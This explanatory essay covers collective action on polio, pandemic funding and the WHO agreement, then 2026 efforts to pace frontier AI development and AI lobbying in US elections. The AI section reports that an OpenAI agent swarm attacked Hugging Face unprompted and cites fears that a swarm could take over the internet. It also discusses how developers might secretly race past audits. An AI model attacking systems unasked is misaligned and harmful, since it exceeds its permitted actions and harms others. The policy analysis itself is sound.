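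Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed an obvious rash, but polio paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so the virus can spread for months unnoticed. The oral vaccine has to stay cold and requires several doses. In places where few people are immune, the weakened virus in the vaccine can also spread and regain the ability to paralyse.

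Polio eradication also has a lobby, which smallpox eradication lacked. Rotary International, a network of service clubs, has raised money for it and pressed governments to contribute. Shortages of money have still delayed the work, including in 2003, when the eradication programme cancelled or postponed some of its activities. But more money alone would not have been enough, because militants have killed vaccinators in parts of Pakistan and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan. Other countries can fund a government that cannot afford to eliminate a disease, but the money does not help where the people in control keep vaccinators out.

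The delay has reduced the economic return on polio eradication. In 2004, Barrett cited an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year by ending polio vaccination. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth $50 billion if they start immediately, but less than half as much if they start 26 years late, which is now the best case. The programme has also prevented millions of cases of paralysis.

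*Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes a series of papers in *Science* in 2006 in which critics questioned whether polio eradication was possible and proposed spending more on routine vaccination instead. According to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, the missed polio deadlines have made donors reluctant to support a similar campaign against measles, just as the failure to eradicate malaria had made donors wary of smallpox eradication.

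### Two dollars a head for the next pandemic

Pandemic preparedness involves several kinds of public good. Spotting outbreaks early is close to a weakest-link good, because a new virus can spread from whichever country has the poorest surveillance. Developing a vaccine is a best-shot good. Hospital capacity and stocks of masks mostly protect the country that pays for them.

In 2021, a panel set up by the G20 called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. That is about $1.90 per person worldwide, or roughly $12 per person in rich countries if only those countries paid. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would reduce world output by a total of $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, which is 920 times the annual funding the panel proposed.

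Preparedness would not prevent every pandemic, so its cost should be compared with the losses it would avoid. If the chance of a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 is 2% a year, the average loss is $276 billion a year, and spending $15 billion a year pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 5.4%. If the spending halved the loss, any country with more than 11% of the benefit would have reason to pay the whole sum alone. The United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, would probably meet that threshold. If the spending reduced the loss by only a fifth, the threshold would be 27%, and probably no country would meet it.

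Governments have raised much less than the panel proposed. The panel wanted $10 billion of the yearly sum to go through a new fund. In November 2022, governments launched the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts. According to the Pandemic Fund (2026), 28 governments and other donors had pledged nearly $3 billion by June 2026, which is less than $1 billion a year.

The Pandemic Fund received nearly all of its pledges in its first two years. It started with $2 billion, and Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reports that it had secured another $982 million by the end of a pledging event in Brazil in late 2024.

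The fund has awarded $1.4 billion in grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and training. It says the grants attracted another $10.1 billion, including $4 billion from the budgets of the countries receiving them. Some of that money might have gone to the same projects without the grants. The fund's board reports in *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) that countries applied for more than six times as much as was available. Applying takes little effort, so this probably overstates what countries would pay for themselves, but it suggests that a lack of projects isn't limiting the spending.

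### An agreement without its main bargain

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. They left out the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share dangerous viruses and the products that companies make from them.

A country that finds a new virus helps everyone by sharing it quickly, because companies need samples or genetic sequences to design tests and vaccines. But announcing an outbreak can reduce the country's trade and tourism, and richer countries may buy up the resulting vaccine, which is why Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, companies that take part in the sharing system would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

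Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a virus. The timing matters because a country that has shared a sequence has nothing left to withhold. A company can promise vaccines beforehand and then sell them to whoever pays most, so the value of the promise depends on how well it can be enforced. However, strict conditions on access could delay research when speed matters most.

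Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the WHO's members gave them another year. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, countries can sign and ratify the agreement only after they have adopted the annex, so none has ratified it. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. In the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft for a September meeting of world leaders, governments said that the world was still "insufficiently prepared" and that they looked forward to a "timely conclusion" of the talks.

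The United States stayed out of the final negotiations on the agreement. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and it left a year later. The agreement can work without the United States, but American companies make many of the vaccines that other countries would want to share. The agreement also doesn't require countries to contribute money, so it would not raise the $15 billion a year even if every country ratified it.

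### Free riding or short-sightedness

Free riding can explain why a country gives little to the Pandemic Fund, but not why it neglects its own hospitals or lets its stock of masks expire. Short-sighted governments would neglect both. The two explanations therefore lead us to expect different things:

| | If countries free ride | If governments are short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Protection that mainly benefits other countries | Too little | Too little |
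| Protection that mainly benefits the country itself | Enough | Too little |
| Spending after a disaster | Little change | A jump, then a decline |

Many countries had too few masks and hospital beds in 2020, which fits short-sightedness better than free-riding. But some might have been too poor to buy more, or have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Floods and storms are a better test, because the damage stays mostly within one country and its government can tax everyone who would benefit from protection.

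Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disasters, government spending and election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. That estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe the damage that was prevented, but preparedness would be a good investment even if the estimate were several times too high.

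The US government's disaster spending has largely fit these incentives. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness, and 97% to relief. Other countries could not have free-ridden on most of the protection that preparedness provides, but states and towns could, since they may spend less on flood defences if they expect the federal government to pay for the damage.

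Impatience alone does not explain such neglect. At a discount rate of 5%, a return of $15 for every $1 spent is worth having unless the benefit is more than 55 years away. Even a president who cared only about a four-year term would gain if voters noticed the benefits. If the $15 arrived evenly over 30 years, $2 of it would arrive within the term. But voters don't see a prevented flood the way they see a relief cheque.

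Voters may also not know how good an investment preparedness is. The 2021 study that Route Fifty describes found that opposition came from a lack of information or from misconceptions, not from a lack of personal experience of disasters. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to spend time learning about policies, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. Each voter can therefore free ride by leaving that work to others, which may partly explain why governments seem short-sighted.

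The smallpox campaign supports both explanations. Sweden made large donations while France and Italy made none, which looks like free riding. But free riding cannot explain why the $2.4 million budget of 1966 passed so narrowly, because members paid for it through compulsory fees and none could leave its share to the others. Fenner and colleagues blame short horizons. Governments and donors planned three to five years ahead, and most lost interest in smallpox after five or six years, including governments whose own people were still catching it. Governments also get less thanks for preventing disease than for treating it, because people who never fall ill have no reason to thank them.

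The stalled pledges to the Pandemic Fund fit this pattern, since most of the money came while memories of Covid-19 were fresh. Free riding could also explain the stall, as could the cuts many rich countries have made to foreign aid for other reasons. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports a proposal to treat preparedness as part of national security. Voters accept that armies need money in peacetime, so this approach might protect spending on preparedness between pandemics. Some of the proposal's supporters run drug companies that would sell the vaccines and treatments, which gives preparedness the kind of lobby that smallpox eradication never had. But a government that thinks of preparedness as defence may spend the money on its own stockpiles and leave disease surveillance in poor countries as weak as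 before.

Compulsory fees deal with free riding more directly. According to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025), members agreed to raise their fees by 20% in the same week that they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. A country can still avoid the fees by leaving the organisation, and the United States, which paid the most, left eight months later.

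## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI development

In 2026, executives and staff at several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, argued that the industry might need to slow down and that competition made it hard for any company to do so alone. They used the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The worst harm that AI developers fear has not happened, and people disagree about how likely it is, whereas governments that acted on smallpox and the ozone hole could count the deaths and measure the hole.

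### From a blog post to a six-week delay

On 4 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post called "When AI Builds Itself". The post was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one still. Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote the post, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

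They described a collective action problem. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, they thought a slowdown would mean little unless several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, and each could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic offered conditional cooperation. Lawfare reports that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

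On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

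John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed the letter partly because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An engineer who thinks that only she is concerned has little reason to speak up, much like the people in the 125-country climate survey who underestimated how many others would pay. A public list of names can show her that others are concerned too.

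In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (Amodei, 2026). He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

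Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing, though doing so required no sacrifice from them.

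At the end of November, Anthropic sacrificed development time by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require every frontier developer to observe such waits. He still rejected a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

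### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of how AI progress might accelerate. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Training starts later, but Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

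The group expected more from waiting periods. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
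| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than the period itself because it applies again to each new model. But the effect is modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is about a third of a year.

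All these figures come from one model, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates doesn't confirm either. Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide ranges. In estimating the effect of the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic's restraint may have an indirect effect that the estimates leave out. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which safe practices spread because they are profitable. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies she turned down why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is the kind of local benefit that Ostrom emphasised. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads this race by building more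 powerful AI, which also spurs its rivals to go faster. A good reputation can make a safety practice profitable, but it is less likely to make up for a company losing its place at the frontier.

### When starting first pays

Like any promise to cooperate, Anthropic's offer to pause if others do is more credible in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that the risk determines which game the developers are in. In its model, two developers each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1, but each start does expected damage of *r* to both.

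Suppose the risks add up, so that two starts do twice the damage of one. Starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each developer starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between one half and 1. At *r* = ¾, for example, both developers start and each loses half a point, though both would have stayed at zero if neither had started.

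The risks might not add up, however. Self-improving AI may be either disastrous or safe no matter who builds it. If so, once one developer has started, the other faces the full damage whether or not it joins in, and gains 1 if it does. At *r* = 1.5, neither would start alone, but each would start if it expected the other to, which makes the game a stag hunt.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle column of the table shows the case where a second start adds half as much damage as the first.

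| Damage from the first start | Second start adds the same again | Second start adds half as much | Second start adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start and gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 3 | Neither starts | Neither starts | Stag hunt |

In the right-hand column, a developer should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/*r*. Developers therefore need less trust in each other when the technology looks more dangerous, since this threshold falls from 67% when *r* is 1.5 to 33% when *r* is 3.

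They do need to agree that it's dangerous. If one of them believes that *r* is 0.25, it will start regardless. The other may believe that *r* is 1.5, but once the first has started, it should start too if the risks aren't additive. Evidence about the risk could therefore help cooperation more than promises would, provided both sides believe it.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks both could end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always lit tiny ones and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. AI developers have similarly grown used to everyone pushing ahead with earlier models, which could do less harm.

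### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Conitzer's model, developers decide once, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to what others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances in the background.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold, and racing means advancing at speed 1.

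A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race, and at the slower rate *g*(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate, but it risks disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the true, changing hazard does.

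If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing and cannot sustain pacing. The second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the second, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

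In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, which makes the cutoffs 0.5 and 1. The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace. The table gives the value of each path, in years of current profit, for two firms that start level at the threshold.

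| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.2 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 9% a year | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

At 9%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's profits are worth 3.70 years of current profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, they are worth 3.40 years, compared with 3.45 if the leader had raced from the start. The leader risks 0.05 years of profit to gain 0.25, so it should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that the rival will do the same.

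A lead can also prevent pacing. If the hazard were 6%, two tied firms would still earn more by pacing together. But the firm with the small lead would earn 3.85 by racing and only 3.70 by waiting for its rival, even if the rival were certain to pace afterward.

The top row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which both firms prefer a hazard of 4% a year to pacing, even though it means a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. The firms have no trouble coordinating, but the model includes only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. An agreement between them wouldn't help the public, though a law might. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

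Faster safety research also helps, because firms have less to gain by racing when they can move almost as fast safely. Suppose the hazard is a constant 4% a year whenever the leader is above the threshold. If the threshold rises at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 2.5% and 5%, and pacing becomes an equilibrium.

The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a group of specialists who tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Their answers ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not spread across the universe in space probes. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that developers will find it much harder to cooperate if they cannot agree on where the threshold is.

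### Models that rivals cannot see

In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model described so far, each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. But developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so in another version each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races for a time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can react, and it keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

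Pacing can therefore survive only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 6% a year | 10 or 11 months |

With a longer delay, the firms again face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off pacing but each would gain by secretly racing. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 10%, however, they can sustain pacing no matter how long the delay is.

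Fudenberg and Koh mention Amodei's embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the delay. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. A firm can gain from this openness because its rivals have less reason to race if they can see that it is pacing itself.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests a stricter rule, under which a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Rivals would then see every model before it could speed up research, but hackers would also get access, and some models may be dangerous to release at all.

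An auditor could also check a waiting period without making the model public. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer files a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days have passed. If it later starts using that version for other work, the auditor can compare the hashes and see when the wait began. But catching a model whose hash was never filed would take someone with access to the company's computers.

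### Few developers, little trust

Olson's problem of group size is much milder here than in most of the earlier cases. There are perhaps a dozen serious frontier developers, most of them in the United States and China. Olson would call them an intermediate group, small enough for members to notice what the others do and respond. Unlike climate policy, a slowdown doesn't require winning over millions of households.

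But pacing is close to a weakest-link good, because a single developer that refuses to pace can undo the restraint of the rest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind doesn't reduce the danger by slowing down. If six developers are each independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that they all do is 53%. With twelve developers, it is 28%. The number that must comply may also grow, since companies that are behind today could reach the same level later.

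People worry most about coordination between the United States and China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

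Amodei also wants talks with China, but he wants to keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These aims conflict. He says coordinated pacing would let American companies keep their lead, but a Chinese developer gains little from an agreement that keeps it in second place. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up, and both firms pace only after that. An American company might accept an American rival catching up, but the US government is unlikely to accept China doing so.

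Verification is harder than it was for the ozone treaty, where scientists could detect illegal emissions from the air. Outsiders can see that a data centre is using power, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two governments have made a modest start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The companies also have a lot to gain from leading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. Other critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

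Anthropic's position can be read cynically or charitably. A leader gains if everyone has to hold their current place, but it also has the most to lose by slowing down alone. Its six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its proposals, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the year or two Amodei wants.

American companies cannot simply settle the matter among themselves either, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks like an antitrust violation. The *Lawfare* article argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages developers from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

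### Whether slowing down is cheap

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He started from Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones concluded that spending more than 1% of output a year would be justified under a wide range of assumptions, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

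His answer depends on how much risk the money removes, which nobody knows. It also addresses only the cost of safety work, while the main drawback of pacing is that people have to wait longer for any benefits AI would bring. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 10%, but not for someone who puts it at 1%. Giving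 weight to future generations favours delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a slowdown would only postpone the benefits of AI.

A slowdown would do far more harm if it became permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once it stopped. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress, and people might never get the benefits of superintelligence. This is a stronger objection to a halt than to pacing, which would still let companies sell their models and train new ones.

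So pacing is a less clear bargain than smallpox eradication was. A delay of a few months is probably cheap for the world if the risk is anywhere near as high as many people in the industry believe. It might still be expensive for the company that delays, which alone loses business while everyone shares the safety. The case for a delay of several years depends much more on how large the risk is and what researchers would do with the time.

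### What humanity's record suggests

People who expect the attempt to fail often point to climate change, Covid-19 and nuclear weapons. Much of this argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers work on AI safety. Many people had hoped that if AI advanced gradually, the world would have time to notice problems and fix them. In 2020, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote on the forum that she doubted time alone would be enough, because many governments had acted late on Covid-19 despite weeks of warning and experience of earlier epidemics.

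Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, was more hopeful in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought people had given up on coordination too easily, and she listed valuable technologies the world had held back from, including human cloning and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Many countries refrained from cloning people even though no treaty required it. Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since a country gains nothing by being first to build something that kills its own people too. Her point matches the cases in Conitzer's table where the damage is above 1 and no developer would start alone.

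The small number of developers supports Grace's view. Stopping Covid-19 required billions of people to change how they lived, and cutting emissions affects almost every industry. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI would have to deal with only a few companies and the data centres they use. But the developers of cloning never stood to gain trillions of dollars or a military advantage, so the world's restraint on cloning is weak evidence that it would show restraint on AI.

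Nuclear weapons did offer a military advantage, and their history supports both sides. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. Later they agreed on limits that each could verify, and the number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Rivals that deeply distrusted each other learned to hold back, but only after a long and dangerous race. If the greatest danger from AI comes during the race itself, restraint that late would not help.

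Grace's list also includes nuclear power, which many countries restricted or abandoned even though it kills far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. Countries can evidently slow a profitable technology, but they don't always choose the right one or start again when the reasons for stopping turn out to be weak.

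## Lobbying, elections and public opinion on AI law

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, although several leading developers say they want one. In US climate politics, companies with a lot to lose from a bill helped reduce its chances of passing, even though it would have benefited far more people. AI companies could do the same to a safety bill, but they disagree about regulation, and some have spent heavily to support it.

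### Who would gain and who would lose

A developer's losses depend on the rule. For a company worth $1 trillion whose investors discount future profits at 10% a year, audits costing $50 million every year would lower its value by $500 million. A rule that delayed all its profits by 60 days would lower it by about $16 billion, more than thirty times as much. Chip makers would hardly notice the audits, but they would sell fewer chips if training slowed down. Venture capital firms own stakes in many young companies, and for some of those even an audit would be a large expense.

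The public's stake is spread across many people, but it may still be substantial for each of them. US agencies value preventing one death at $10 million. At that rate, cutting everyone's risk of death by one in ten thousand is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole country. Nobody knows whether a given law would cut the risk by that much. Even if it would, Olson's argument about lobbying still applies. A company that would lose $16 billion has good reason to spend millions opposing the law, while a citizen who gives $10 to support it gets almost nothing back.

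### What the money bought in the midterms

AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

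Two rival networks did most of this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

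These were some of their contests, from the accounts by Stan and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham ($4.1 million by White's count) | Graham lost |
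| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $1 million for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $0.6 million against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and his race took more than 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups backed by figures from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Part of their aim was to frighten other legislators, and his defeat might do that. But Public First outspent them in that race by nearly two to one, so it is hard to credit the result to their money. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also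 campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White's better-known total of $250 million includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which put $64 million into one Ohio Senate race and lost. The AI groups' losses are weak evidence that their support put voters off, because most of their losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

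Much of the money in safe seats was probably not meant to change the result. White notes that a small gift to a candidate who is certain to win can still buy goodwill. The groups also made no case about AI in some of their ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The industry would have had less reason to campaign on other issues if it thought voters shared its views on regulation.

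### State laws and the attempts to override them

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report serious incidents. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fine down from $30 million to $3 million, which is 0.0003% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

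Companies that opposed these laws had less success in replacing them with a weaker national rule. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold federal grants from states that had them.

The order did not seem to deter the states. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House had shown no sign of carrying out its threats. By October, Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow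 their own safety plans.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in Congress that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules on frontier AI with national ones. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

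Concentrated interests explain some of this. The state laws that survived are mild, and AP notes that governors had blocked broader ones because they thought them too hard on the industry. But a few rich companies cannot simply get their way, or Congress would have overridden the state laws by now. Getting anything through Congress is hard, which hinders companies seeking a national override as much as campaigners seeking national safety rules. State governments are also well organised and have their own powers to defend.

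Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any regulation Democrats pass, according to an interview in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so it would need many Republican votes.

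### Wide support, low priority

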